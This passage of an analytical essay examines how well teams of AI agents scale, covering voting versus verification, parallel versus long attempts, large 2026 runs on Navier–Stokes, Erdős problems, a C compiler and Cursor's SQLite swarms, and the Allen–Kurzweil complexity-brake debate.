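Effective team size in this paper mostly measures how varied the answers are, not how good they are, so thirty agents that all give the right answer count as one. This helps explain why Qwen3-8B, which reasons before answering and answered 87% of the MMLU-Hard questions correctly on its own, had the lowest ceiling there (1.0). When Bertalanič and Fortuna measured whether agents were right or wrong together, teams on the word problems reached a ceiling in every condition. Much of the extra variety without debate therefore came from different wrong answers.

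Team accuracy hardly depended on how the agents communicated. On the word problems, it rose from 10% to between 26% and 28% whether agents debated or reread their own answers. The gain came from looking at the question a second time, which a single agent can also do.

The paper also states that independent samples are uncorrelated by construction, but its own fits give c between 0.43 and 0.93 for answers given before any communication. Separate runs don't affect each other, but a model asked the same question twice often gives the same answer. Fortuna and Bertalanič's later explanation in terms of difficulty is more convincing.

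The most useful result for planning may be that a small trial predicts the efficiency of larger teams. Fits based on two, three and five agents predicted efficiency for up to 30 agents with an average error of 5 to 12%, depending on the model. A fitted power law was wrong by 31% or more. However, results from 30 agents answering short questions are a weak basis for predicting how thousands would perform over days, because long tasks give agents more chances to take different routes.

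*When Agents Disagree* (2026) confirms that models from one family correlate more than models from different families. But mixing models can lower accuracy, because some are weaker than others. The best five-model combination Fortuna and Bertalanič found answered 83.2% of the questions correctly by majority vote, compared with 86.8% for its strongest member alone. Mixing did better on rough numerical estimates, such as how much of something a country consumes. The combined estimates of five small models from different developers were off by 1.45 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 1.80 for the best of the five.

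### Recognising the right answer

The model described earlier has a 90% chance of answering each of half the questions correctly and a 10% chance on each of the rest. If its wrong answers to a question are always the same, a majority vote of 30 copies gets nearly all the easy questions right and nearly all the hard ones wrong. It scores about 50% overall, no better than one copy. But if a checker can recognise a right answer, 30 copies solve 98% of the questions, because the chance that all 30 fail on a hard question is only 4%. The ceiling on effective team size therefore limits voting and averaging far more than it limits a team with a reliable checker.

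Fortuna and Bertalanič measured the gap between the two on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | One agent right | At least one of 30 right | Gain from voting, 2 to 30 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 34.3% | 54.4% | +0.3 points |
| GSM-Hard (same, larger numbers) | 18.0% | 28.9% | +1.0 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 29.7% | 47.1% | +1.3 |
| MMLU-Hard (specialist knowledge) | 52.4% | 67.7% | +0.8 |
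| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 83.1% | 88.4% | +0.8 |

With more votes, the result settles on the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. The gap between how often the vote is right and how often at least one agent is right is somewhat exaggerated here, partly because 30 agents guessing on a multiple-choice question would almost always include one that was right. The prompts also asked the models to answer before explaining their reasoning. Two models that reasoned first anyway gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from voting with 30 agents instead of one. Voting can therefore help when the reasoning varies enough, but the gains still level off.

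*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves, for a simplified model in which every pair of agents has the same positive correlation, that some error remains however large the team, even with the best possible rule for combining the answers. A checker avoids this limit because it adds information that the answers don't contain, such as the result of running a program.

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of checker matters. Five inexpensive models each wrote three programs for each of 100 programming problems, making 500 sets of three. In 457 sets, at least one program was correct. Picking the program that passed the most of the problem's published example tests gave 453 correct submissions. When the same model read its three programs and picked one, 376 submissions were correct, fewer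 than the 419 from a single attempt.

Most of the judge's losses came from failing to return a usable choice rather than from choosing wrongly. Submitting the first available program in those cases raised the total to 437. The tests still chose better, leading to a correct submission in 94 of the 98 sets that contained both correct and incorrect programs, compared with 78 for the judge with this fallback. They also used no tokens. In mathematics, where no tests were available, the judge with a fallback got 186 of 292 right and voting got 182, a difference that could be due to chance.

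Software tests are less strict than a proof assistant, because a faulty program can pass them. Even rare mistakes by a checker matter when right answers are also rare. If 1% of attempts are right and the checker also accepts 1% of the wrong ones, only about half of the accepted answers are right. If only 0.1% of attempts are right, that share falls to 9%. Making more attempts doesn't change the share, so a very hard problem needs a much stricter checker than an easy one.

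Trying again also requires that a failed attempt do no harm. An agent that has sent an email or changed a customer's account can't undo the action and start over. For such tasks, Yang and colleagues had the models draft several plans, choose one and carry out only that. This didn't raise average success on either type of agent task they tested, and it lowered success on office-style tasks by more than four percentage points. Some models often failed to produce a usable plan or choice, though, so the result doesn't settle whether comparing several good plans would help.

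### One long attempt or many short ones

In a fair comparison, one agent spends the whole token budget on a single long attempt, in which it can build on its earlier work.

In the formula for repeated attempts, adding agents raises k, the number of attempts, and making attempts longer raises p, the chance that each one succeeds. When p is small, doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles the chance of success. Doubling the length of each attempt is therefore better if it raises p from 1% to 3%, but worse if it raises p only to 1.2%. How much a longer attempt raises p depends on the model, the task and how long the attempts already are, so it isn't surprising that experiments disagree.

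In two studies from 2025, parallel attempts were more accurate than one long attempt. In *ParaThinker*, a vote over 64 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each was far more accurate than one attempt with the same total budget of about two million tokens. *Does Thinking More always Help?* reports that with 16,000 tokens, parallel attempts were about 22% more accurate than a single attempt in which the model was prompted to continue after reaching an answer. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and in some of the longer attempts they reached a good answer and then abandoned it.

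*The Sequential Edge* (2025) found the opposite for similar budgets. With 2,000 to 16,000 tokens per question, a 30-billion-parameter model that repeatedly refined its answer beat a vote over parallel attempts by 6.6 to 8.9 percentage points on graduate-level science questions. The way attempts were extended may explain part of the disagreement, because refining an answer is a more definite task than following a bare instruction to keep thinking.

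Long chains of dependent steps favour a single attempt more clearly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) compared a model that reasoned before each step with a vote over several quick answers that used about as many tokens. Reasoning helped much more than voting, which helped only slightly. If an attempt is too short to complete the necessary steps, its chance of success, p, is close to zero, and running more such attempts adds little.

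One attempt by a better model can solve more problems than a weaker model that revises its answer or chooses among several attempts. Yang and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 60 mathematics problems. It solved 46 with one attempt, 48 when it criticised and revised its answer, and 52 when it chose among three attempts. Choosing among three cost $0.176 per problem at peak prices, almost twice as much as revision, so the two methods didn't have equal budgets. One attempt by Claude Opus 5.5, a more expensive model, solved 57 problems at $0.103 each.

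Agents that talk to each other have done worse than separate attempts in most fair comparisons. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies and found that communicating teams scored on average 4.2 percentage points below single agents that could sample several answers or had a matched budget. In one of the studies, a single run averaged 67.0%, a debate among five agents 71.5% and a vote of five 74.7%. The vote used the agents' answers from before the debate, so debating used more compute and lowered the score. A comparison with only the single run would have shown a misleading gain of 4.5 points from debate.

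*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) explains why a single agent with the full text could, in principle, do at least as well as several agents that exchange messages. A message summarizes what its sender knows, so it can't contain more information about the answer than the text it came from. This argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of the text, but real models can lose track of a long one. Multiple agents could also still do better when each has evidence that the others lack and there is too much for one agent to take in.

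Parallel attempts also finish much sooner than a single long attempt with the same token budget. At 100 tokens per second per attempt, 64 parallel attempts of 32,000 tokens each take a little over five minutes, while a single attempt using the same total takes almost six hours. A customer in a hurry may prefer the parallel attempts even if the long one is somewhat more accurate.

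## Large agent runs on a single problem

Most of the experiments described so far used a few dozen agents at most and lasted minutes or hours. In 2026, several companies set much larger groups to work on a single goal for days or weeks. These runs test the limits on adding agents more severely, but their results are harder to interpret because the companies were trying to produce a proof or a program rather than measure the effect of team size.

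### Navier–Stokes with 10,000 agents

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians didn't know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time, or whether viscosity always prevents this. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a breakdown can happen.

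The effort began on 1 September, after OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. They set an internal model, still in training and more capable than GPT-6 Astra, to work on all the open Millennium problems and some others they considered easier. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups, and each agent could message the others in its group. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, while others tried to prove that they can break down. In its account, OpenAI doesn't explain how the roughly 10,000 agents in the successful group split the work among themselves.

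One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that the Euler equations can break down even when no outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's researchers then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of the big problems, moved agents to it from the others and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to pick out the most useful ideas from each group, and put these into new prompts. The group that found the proof had received such prompts and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a proof assistant, and verifying it.

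Several of these steps had to happen in order. Agents that built on the Euler solution had to wait for it, and Codex couldn't collect ideas until the groups had produced some. If the Euler group started at the same time as the first agents, the agents that used its result had about 38 hours left. The Lean work had to wait for a finished proof and took 16% of the project's 105 hours. If that work couldn't go any faster, an instant search would have made the whole project about six times as fast.

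Formalisation can take much more work than that. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model whose Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. The short proof cited a deep theorem that Lean's library didn't yet contain, so the formal version had to derive it from first principles.

The Navier–Stokes agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens. If 10,000 agents did all of this, each wrote an average of 13 million tokens and sent 270 messages, or about three an hour. If each message went to only one other agent, at least about 95% of the almost 50 million pairs of agents never exchanged one directly. The agents wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent, so sending messages probably took up little of their output, but the figures don't include the tokens they used to read messages.

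OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). At GPT-6 Astra's public price, 130 billion output tokens would cost $6.5 million, although the internal model may cost more or less to run. The agents used another 170 billion tokens on the other problems. An estimate of the cost of solving a problem this way should include some of that spending, because OpenAI didn't know in advance which problem the agents would solve.

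### The proof's standing and the dispute over credit

OpenAI published a 165-page proof along with the Lean version. The Clay institute can't award the prize until late 2028 at the earliest. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, according to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?* OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the money.

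In September 2026, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* treated the problem as solved, while NDTV Profit called the proof a claim that still needed independent scrutiny. The Lean check makes a gap in the reasoning unlikely, provided the formal statement matches the official problem. The official problem has four versions, and OpenAI says its proof settles the two that allow an outside force on the fluid. Whether a viscous fluid can break down without such a force remains open.

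The rumour that prompted the run turned out to be about the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They had shown that the Euler equations can break down when an outside force pushes on the fluid, a result that Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* describes as a stepping stone to Navier–Stokes. They had worked on such problems for nearly a year with the help of Codex and Anthropic's Claude.

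Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had access to the pair's Codex sessions, which contained drafts of the project, or had trained on them. He said OpenAI told him the model hadn't looked up user data but didn't answer when he asked again about training, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). He added that he was making no accusation. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release and that the proofs differ significantly. It acknowledges the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem. It says it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

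The dispute also affects what the run shows about team size. If the agents had learned some of the pair's ideas from training data, they would have had less to discover. Even the rumour alone helped, because it suggested that current methods could solve a Millennium problem and led OpenAI to commit the computing power. Other mathematicians had also laid groundwork, and Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* mentions recent work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

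### What did the last 9,000 agents add?

The run succeeded once with about 10,000 agents, and OpenAI does not report trying 1,000 agents from the same starting point. The result is therefore consistent with very different assumptions about how much the extra agents helped.

A single success doesn't show how much the last 9,000 of the 10,000 agents contributed. If each agent searched independently and all 10,000 together had a 50% chance of finding the proof in the time available, 1,000 agents would have had only a 6.7% chance, and the other 9,000 would have raised it to 50%. But the Euler solution and the improved model may have made the proof almost certain for any group of 100, in which case the last 9,000 agents added practically nothing except cost.

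The Euler result doesn't provide the missing comparison, because the problems were different and the Navier–Stokes agents had the Euler solution. The Euler run used 100 agents for 50 hours, or 5,000 agent-hours. The Navier–Stokes run used less than the 880,000 agent-hours that 10,000 agents would make in 88 hours, because The Pioneer reports that it grew from roughly 100 agents to as many as 10,000. OpenAI also switched the agents to a further trained version of the model during that run, so an improvement after the switch could be due to the new model, the extra agents, the shared ideas or more time.

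A fair test would run teams of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents several times each, using a fixed version of the model and the same prompts, including the Euler solution. The model and its stored copy of the internet would have to predate the published proof. At GPT-6 Astra's price, a run with 1,000 agents would cost about $650,000 if each agent used as many tokens as in the original run, so ten runs of that size would cost about as much as the original.

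### Repeated attempts at Erdős problems

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős benchmark comes closer to a controlled experiment. Paul Erdős was a 20th-century mathematician who posed hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of them, selected 68 open conjectures he considered especially interesting and difficult. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, so a program can check every answer. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, and the other four models solved none.

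They then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and varying the agent's set-up. This raised the number of solved conjectures to five. The table covers all attempts, including those in the benchmark run.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Hours taken by each success | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1 | 2 of 4 | 27, 84 | $405, $1,384 |
| No. 74 | 6 of 6 | 5, 6, 8, 12, 15, 19 | $47 to $271 |
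| No. 126 | 4 of 4 | 8, 9, 16, 17 | $154 to $249 |
| No. 548 | 1 of 3 | 20 | $363 |
| No. 571 | 1 of 3 | 41 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – | – |

The benchmark run nominally cost about $20,000, and all attempts together cost more than $220,000. Spending about eleven times as much produced two and a half times as many solutions, which looks like sharply diminishing returns.

The nominal cost is too low, however. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices at the time, so the software counted tokens at a cheaper model's prices and let each attempt spend almost twice the intended amount. Failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each, so the whole run cost about $37,000. Astra solved three conjectures in that run, but the solution to No. 1 didn't count towards the score because it cost $405. Increasing spending from $37,000 to $220,000 raised the total from three to five. If the number of solutions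 grew as a power of spending, the exponent would be about 0.3. That estimate depends on two extra solutions, each found in only one of three attempts.

More importantly, this curve, like the results of Brown and colleagues on software faults, covers a collection of problems of unequal difficulty, so it shows little about how returns diminish on any one of them. One attempt would have been enough for No. 74, but a second and third were worth making for Nos. 548 and 571.

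The 172 failures are statistically compatible with an average chance of success on the other 56 conjectures of anywhere from zero to about 1.7% per attempt. If the chance were 1% per attempt for every conjecture, a hundred attempts at each would solve about 35 of them. At roughly $1,100 per attempt, the average implied by Epoch's total, this would cost about $6 million, close to the estimate for the Navier–Stokes run. If the chance were zero, the same attempts would solve none. Adamczewski and Bloom think their results indicate that spending more finds more solutions, and they call for a systematic study of how the number of solutions grows with the budget and the number of attempts.

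The successful attempts also show that racing several agents gains little on a problem that the model usually solves. The six solutions to No. 74 took 11 hours on average, and the fastest took five. If six agents had run at the same time, the first would have finished in about half the average time, but together they would have used about 30 agent-hours instead of 11. For No. 126, racing four agents would have been 1.6 times as fast as running an average single agent. These figures are rough because the attempts didn't all use the same set-up.

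Copies of the model sometimes solved the same problem with different arguments. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think that the six disproofs of No. 74 contain three distinct arguments and the four proofs of No. 126 also contain three, while the two disproofs of No. 1 are essentially the same. This is more variety than the experiments on short questions would suggest, but there are few solutions to compare.

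Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a set of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Astra had repeatedly failed to solve 56 of the conjectures, so at least five of the 17 must be among those. The failures in August therefore didn't mark a lasting limit, but these results don't show whether the later solutions came from more attempts, a better model or human help.

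### Sixteen agents and one bug

In software, the clearest example of extra agents adding nothing comes from Anthropic. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and it cost just under $20,000. The agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million to produce a 100,000-line compiler.

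Agents claimed jobs without an orchestrator, each by saving a small text file in a shared folder. If two tried to claim the same job, the version control system made the second choose another. At first the work divided easily because the compiler failed hundreds of separate tests and each agent could fix a different failure. When the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program.

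The next goal was to compile the Linux kernel, but the agents could no longer divide the work. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' fixes. Sixteen agents cost 16 times as much as one but made no more progress.

Carlini solved this with GCC, a C compiler that he knew to work. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed to run, the fault had to involve the files that Claude's compiler had compiled. This let different agents look for different bugs in different files. Some faults appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, and finding those pairs required another method.

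The kernel had seemed to be one indivisible task because the agents could see only its first failure. Carlini's test made the other failures visible at the same time, which shortened the critical path without changing the bugs or the model. So the 16 agents' lack of progress wasn't inherent in the task. But the test depended on a working compiler that already did what the new one was supposed to do. A team making something new usually has no such reference, so it couldn't divide the work this way.

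Other problems remained after the agents could divide the work well. The compiler produced less efficient code than GCC does with all its optimisations turned off, and new features often broke old ones. The compiler also relies on GCC for a part needed to start Linux on some processors, because the agents' version produced more than 60 kilobytes of code and Linux allows only 32. Carlini concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities. He didn't build the compiler with one agent for comparison. One agent would have needed 32 weeks if the team had lost no time, but the weeks that agents spent on the same kernel bug can't be separated from the total.

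<br>

### Cursor's browser and its database

Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, ran much larger teams. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes attempts to build a web browser from scratch. At first all agents had equal status and claimed jobs in a shared file that only one of them could change at a time. Agents kept the file locked for too long or failed to release it. Twenty agents spent most of their time waiting and got about as much done as two or three, an efficiency of 10 to 15%.

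Cursor removed the locks, but the agents then avoided difficult jobs and made small, safe changes. In the next version, planners divided the work and could appoint more planners, while each worker did one job without talking to other workers. Cursor also tried an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts for all the others. It became a bottleneck, so Cursor removed it and let workers handle conflicts themselves.

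The resulting swarm worked for almost a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. About 2,000 agents were running at its peak, Lin told Willison (2026) in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*. The browser could display Wikipedia and CNN, but slowly, and its engine for JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, didn't work yet. The agents had taken some components from existing software instead of writing them. Lin accepted a steady rate of small errors in the shared code, because requiring every change to compile would have slowed the swarm by making agents wait for each other.

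Lin had seen single agents make good progress on the browser before he tried a team, but he doesn't report a measured comparison between a single agent and the team. An output of a million lines of code in a week doesn't show how much sooner 2,000 agents reached a given quality than 200 would have.

Later in 2026 Cursor made a more useful comparison, which Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. An old and a new version of the swarm each tried to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, with the same models and the same amount of time. The agents had SQLite's 835-page manual but no source code, tests or internet access. Cursor scored the results with millions of database queries whose correct answers were known, and didn't tell the agents about this test.

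After four hours, the new swarm had answered 73% to 85% of the queries correctly, depending on the models, and the old one 11% to 77%. The difference was largest with xAI's Grok 4.5.

| Grok 4.5 | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Length of run | Paused before two hours | Four hours |
| Conflicts between changes | Over 70,000 | Under 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
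| Separate packages of code | 54 | 9 |

In the old run, 1,173 agents changed the most contested file, and planners unaware of each other created three separate packages for the database language SQL. The old swarm also saved about 70 times as many changes as the new one in the same period. If the new swarm kept up its slower pace for four hours, it had at most about one conflict for every two changes, compared with roughly one for every change in the old run. Most of the fall in conflicts therefore came from making far fewer changes, and the extra changes in the old run were evidently unnecessary.

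Cursor changed many things between the two versions. Planners now had to make design decisions themselves and avoid deciding the same question in two branches of the work. They recorded decisions in shared documents, and a separate agent resolved contradictions. When two workers' changes conflicted, a neutral agent merged them, a job similar to the one that had become a bottleneck in the browser project. Workers could flag files that had grown too large, and the system blocked changes to those files until another agent split them up. Cursor also replaced its version control system and had several kinds of reviewers look for mistakes. Lin suspects the reviewers contributed a lot to quality, but Cursor made all these changes together, so the comparison can't show how much each one helped.

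The result still matters for the formulas for coordination overhead, because better organisation greatly reduced the losses with the same models on the same task. The AI model alone therefore does not determine a team's contention or the overhead of coordinating each pair of agents. A curve fitted to the old swarm would have greatly underestimated the new one's performance.

Lin didn't vary the number of agents, and he graded runs with a single agent only informally, so the experiment doesn't measure how much faster a larger team is. He attributes the swarm's success mainly to how it divides the work, rather than to speed. A single agent has to keep track of the whole project while it works on a detail, whereas a planner never writes code and a worker sees only its own piece. If this is the main benefit, a single agent might produce equally good code, more slowly, by doing the pieces one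 at a time and starting afresh for each.

Costs ranged from $1,339 to $10,565 for similar quality. The most expensive run used GPT-5.5 for everything and spent $9,373 on workers. In the cheapest, Claude Opus 4.8 planned and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 did the rest, and the workers cost $411 in total. In the runs that Lin compares, the choice of worker changed the cost more than any measured effect of running agents in parallel. However, SQLite's manual already specified what the program should do, and weak workers may be less useful on a problem for which nobody can write such detailed instructions.

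### Can agents learn to coordinate?

Cursor reduced coordination losses by redesigning the system around the models, but another way is to train the models themselves. In August 2025 Epoch AI argued that models that had learned when to start other agents and how to divide work would replace elaborate instructions with fixed roles. Companies were already spending heavily on training, and prompts such as "let's think step by step" had become unnecessary once training taught models to reason.

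Epoch's main example of the potential gain was Claude Research, whose team of agents did 90.2% better than a single Claude Opus 4 on an internal Anthropic test. The team used 3.75 times as many tokens, and Epoch attributes many of the improvements from multi-agent systems to larger token use. It argues that the ability to use more tokens is itself an advantage, because one agent can't make good use of so many in a single long text. Epoch acknowledges that large gains require tasks whose parts need little shared information. It believes most economically important tasks are like this, but calls the actual share an open problem.

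About five months later the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model with this kind of training. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), its technical report, describes an orchestrator that decides for itself how to break up a task and which specialised agents to create. Its training had to overcome a tendency to do everything in order, so Moonshot measured the orchestrator by the length of the critical path instead of the total number of steps. Its website, Kimi, defines the measure as follows:

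Critical steps = the sum over all stages of (the orchestrator's steps + the steps of the slowest subagent)

Suppose the orchestrator takes 4 steps to set up three subagents, which then need 10, 12 and 30 steps. The total is 56 steps, but only 34 are critical, the 4 setup steps and the slowest subagent's 30. If the orchestrator spends one more step to split the 30-step job into two halves of 15, the critical steps fall to 20. If it splits the 10-step job instead, they rise to 35, because the slowest subagent still needs 30. An orchestrator trained on this measure therefore has no reason to create agents just to have more. But the measure excludes the work of every subagent except the slowest, so by itself it doesn't discourage wasted tokens.

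*Kimi K2.5* reports that Moonshot's trained swarm cut waiting time by a factor of up to 4.5 compared with a single agent. This is evidence that a model can learn to divide suitable tasks. The figure is a best case from the company that sells the model, and it applies to tasks with enough separate parts to allow such a gain.

An outside comparison suggests that models learn to run more agents at once more easily than they learn to save time with them. *SwarmBench* (2026) tested several models as orchestrators. Kimi K2.5 had the most subagents running at the same time on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, with slightly fewer, saved at least as much time. The benchmark measures the saving by comparing the running time with how long the same work would have taken if the subagents had run one after another. This can overstate the advantage over a single agent, which might not have done all that work.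 For instance, if two subagents needlessly read the same document, running them side by side counts as a saving.

A more capable model isn't automatically better at working with other agents. Cursor wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol for its SQLite experiment, but the model took emphasised wording in the prompts too literally, and the swarm went into runaway spirals that Lin hadn't seen with any other model. He used the older GPT-5.5 instead, because there wasn't time to rewrite the prompts and changing them for one model would have made the comparison unfair.

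## The complexity brake: does each advance make the next one harder?

A swarm whose members coordinated perfectly and never repeated each other's work could still slow down as its problem got harder. Allen and Greaves argued this in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an October 2011 article for *MIT Technology Review*. They were responding to Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer who expected the singularity around 2045. Allen and Greaves used that word for a tipping point after which ever smarter machines surpass all human capabilities, and they thought it might come one day, but not for a very long time.

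### From better hardware to a theory of the mind

Kurzweil based his date for the singularity on his "law of accelerating returns", which holds that technologies such as computing improve exponentially. Allen and Greaves first argued that the singularity would need smarter software as well as faster hardware, because running today's programs faster doesn't make them more intelligent. They also objected that Kurzweil's law only extrapolates past trends, and wrote that such laws "will work until they don't" (quoted in Al Fin's *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, a 2011 blog post that reprints long passages from both sides).

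The second premise is that nobody can write this software without first understanding human cognition scientifically, and that researchers had barely begun to do so. Allen and Greaves considered two ways around this, according to AI Impacts' outline of the article. One is to copy a brain without understanding it. They compared this to simulating a bird's flight from a complete diagram of its anatomy, an example highlighted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*. The diagram isn't enough, because flight depends on how the parts work together. The other way is to build an intelligent program from scratch, but they pointed out that the AI of 2011 did well only on narrow tasks. A chess program couldn't play other games, and a medical program with detailed knowledge of the body couldn't work out that a tightrope walker must have good balance.

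The complexity brake is the third premise. In a passage that *Existential risk from AI* reproduces, Allen and Greaves wrote that scientists who study natural systems need more and more specialised knowledge as they go deeper, and must keep extending their theories. Their examples from neuroscience were long-term potentiation (a lasting change in the strength of connections between neurons), the arrangement of the cortex in columns, and the brain's ability to rewire itself. Each discovery made neuroscientists revise something they had thought settled. They also found more variation between neurons as they looked more closely.

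This passage makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that breakthroughs come at irregular and unpredictable times, which makes forecasts unreliable but is compatible with fast progress on average. The second is that the remaining work grows as researchers learn more, and only this is a brake. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes Allen and Greaves as expecting the growth in complexity to end one day, because the brain is finite. They concluded only that the brake would govern progress for the foreseeable future and that 2045 was too early.

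AI Impacts objects that the article contains no measurements. A field that progresses slowly and has far to go may still reach its goal by a given date, and nobody can tell without estimating both the speed and the distance. Data on the brain have grown since the article appeared. Researchers can now record from tens of thousands to millions of neurons at once in small animals, about 100 times as many as 25 years ago, according to *How far are we from a human brain simulation* from the Allen Institute, which Paul Allen founded. They have also gone from mapping the wiring of a worm, which has 302 neurons, to mapping that of an adult fruit fly. But a neuroscientist writing in Nautilus doubts that understanding has kept pace with the data. Allen and Greaves would have predicted roughly this, although the lag could also be because neuroscientists haven't had the new data for long.

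### Similar limits with different causes

The complexity brake makes each advance harder, but unlike Amdahl's Law, it doesn't limit the number of useful workers. If a problem becomes ten times as hard and its parts can be done separately, ten times as many agents can keep up the old pace. If the added work has to be done in order, extra agents can't make up for it, and the two limits compound.

Progress also slows as easy discoveries run out. Gold prospectors start with the deposits near the surface, so later finds take more digging even though the ground hasn't become more complicated, and each find leaves less gold to discover. Under Allen and Greaves's brake, the list of things to find out gets longer instead. A neuroscientist who discovers that one kind of neuron is really five kinds now has to find out what each of them does. A falling rate of discovery fits both explanations, but in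 principle someone could tell them apart by checking whether a field's list of open questions shrinks or grows.

A third cause is the time it takes to learn what others have already found, which economists call the burden of knowledge. It slows AI agents less than people, because agents read much faster. The complexity brake in its strict sense would slow both, because new complexity in a subject means more work for anyone who studies it.

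Computational complexity theory describes how the time an algorithm needs grows with the size of its input, which is different from the complexity brake. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities, for instance, gets much harder as the number of cities increases, but solving one 50-city problem doesn't make the next one harder.

Such theorems also limit practical work less than they seem to, because they usually concern exact answers in the worst case. Gwern points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that people have found exact shortest routes for as many as 85,900 cities. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, they had found a route within 0.0474% of the shortest by 2007. An agent that doesn't need a provably perfect route can avoid most of the difficulty.

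### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil answered in the same magazine a week later. He opened by complaining that Allen cited only an essay from 2001 and seemed not to have read the book whose title Allen was paraphrasing (opening reprinted in Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*).

Kurzweil compared technology to a gas when discussing whether exponential trends can continue. Nobody can predict where one molecule will go, but the gas as a whole behaves very regularly. Similarly, each project is unpredictable, while the overall price and performance of computing follow a steady path. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, researchers looked for a replacement. The comparison is suggestive but overstated. A gas is regular because it contains an enormous number of molecules that obey fixed laws, whereas computing has gone through only a handful of basic technologies, and no law guarantees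 the next one. Kurzweil's forecasting record doesn't settle whether the trends will continue. He graded his predictions as 86% correct, but independent estimates were lower, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025).

He also denied that software lags behind hardware. One of his examples was a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. This is strong evidence that algorithms can improve quickly on a problem that people have already defined exactly, but Allen and Greaves doubted that anyone could define intelligence that way.

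Most of the dispute concerned the brain's complexity. Allen and Greaves had argued that evolution and the environment refined every structure and circuit individually. Kurzweil replied that this is impossible because the design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes, far more than the genome holds. The human genome has about three billion letters, each with four possible values, or roughly 750 million bytes. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) quotes Kurzweil's estimate that lossless compression would reduce this to about 50 million. Kurzweil concluded that the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections must come largely from repetition, and he thought the cortex contains about a billion similar pattern-recognition mechanisms.

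The biologist P. Z. Myers had objected to this argument a year earlier, in Freethought Blogs' *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010). He agreed that the cortex repeats similar elements but wrote that every pyramidal neuron, a common type of brain cell, differs from every other. He argued that these differences matter and that the genome doesn't specify them. Kurzweil could accept much of this, since he acknowledged that experience adds a lot of information to the brain and said that AI systems could learn too.

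A more basic weakness of the genome argument is that it only limits how long a description of the brain's design has to be, and a short description can still be very hard to find and understand. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet people have studied the game's strategy for thousands of years. So even if Kurzweil was right about the 50 million bytes, neuroscience could still get harder with each advance.

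### Capable systems that nobody fully understands

The more damaging reply is that building a mind may not require understanding one. Within days, Cannon (2011) argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that scanning technology lets people simulate systems they don't understand. Allen and Greaves had anticipated that objection with their example of the bird. But Kurzweil also wrote in his reply that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things, and that remark has held up better than his numbers.

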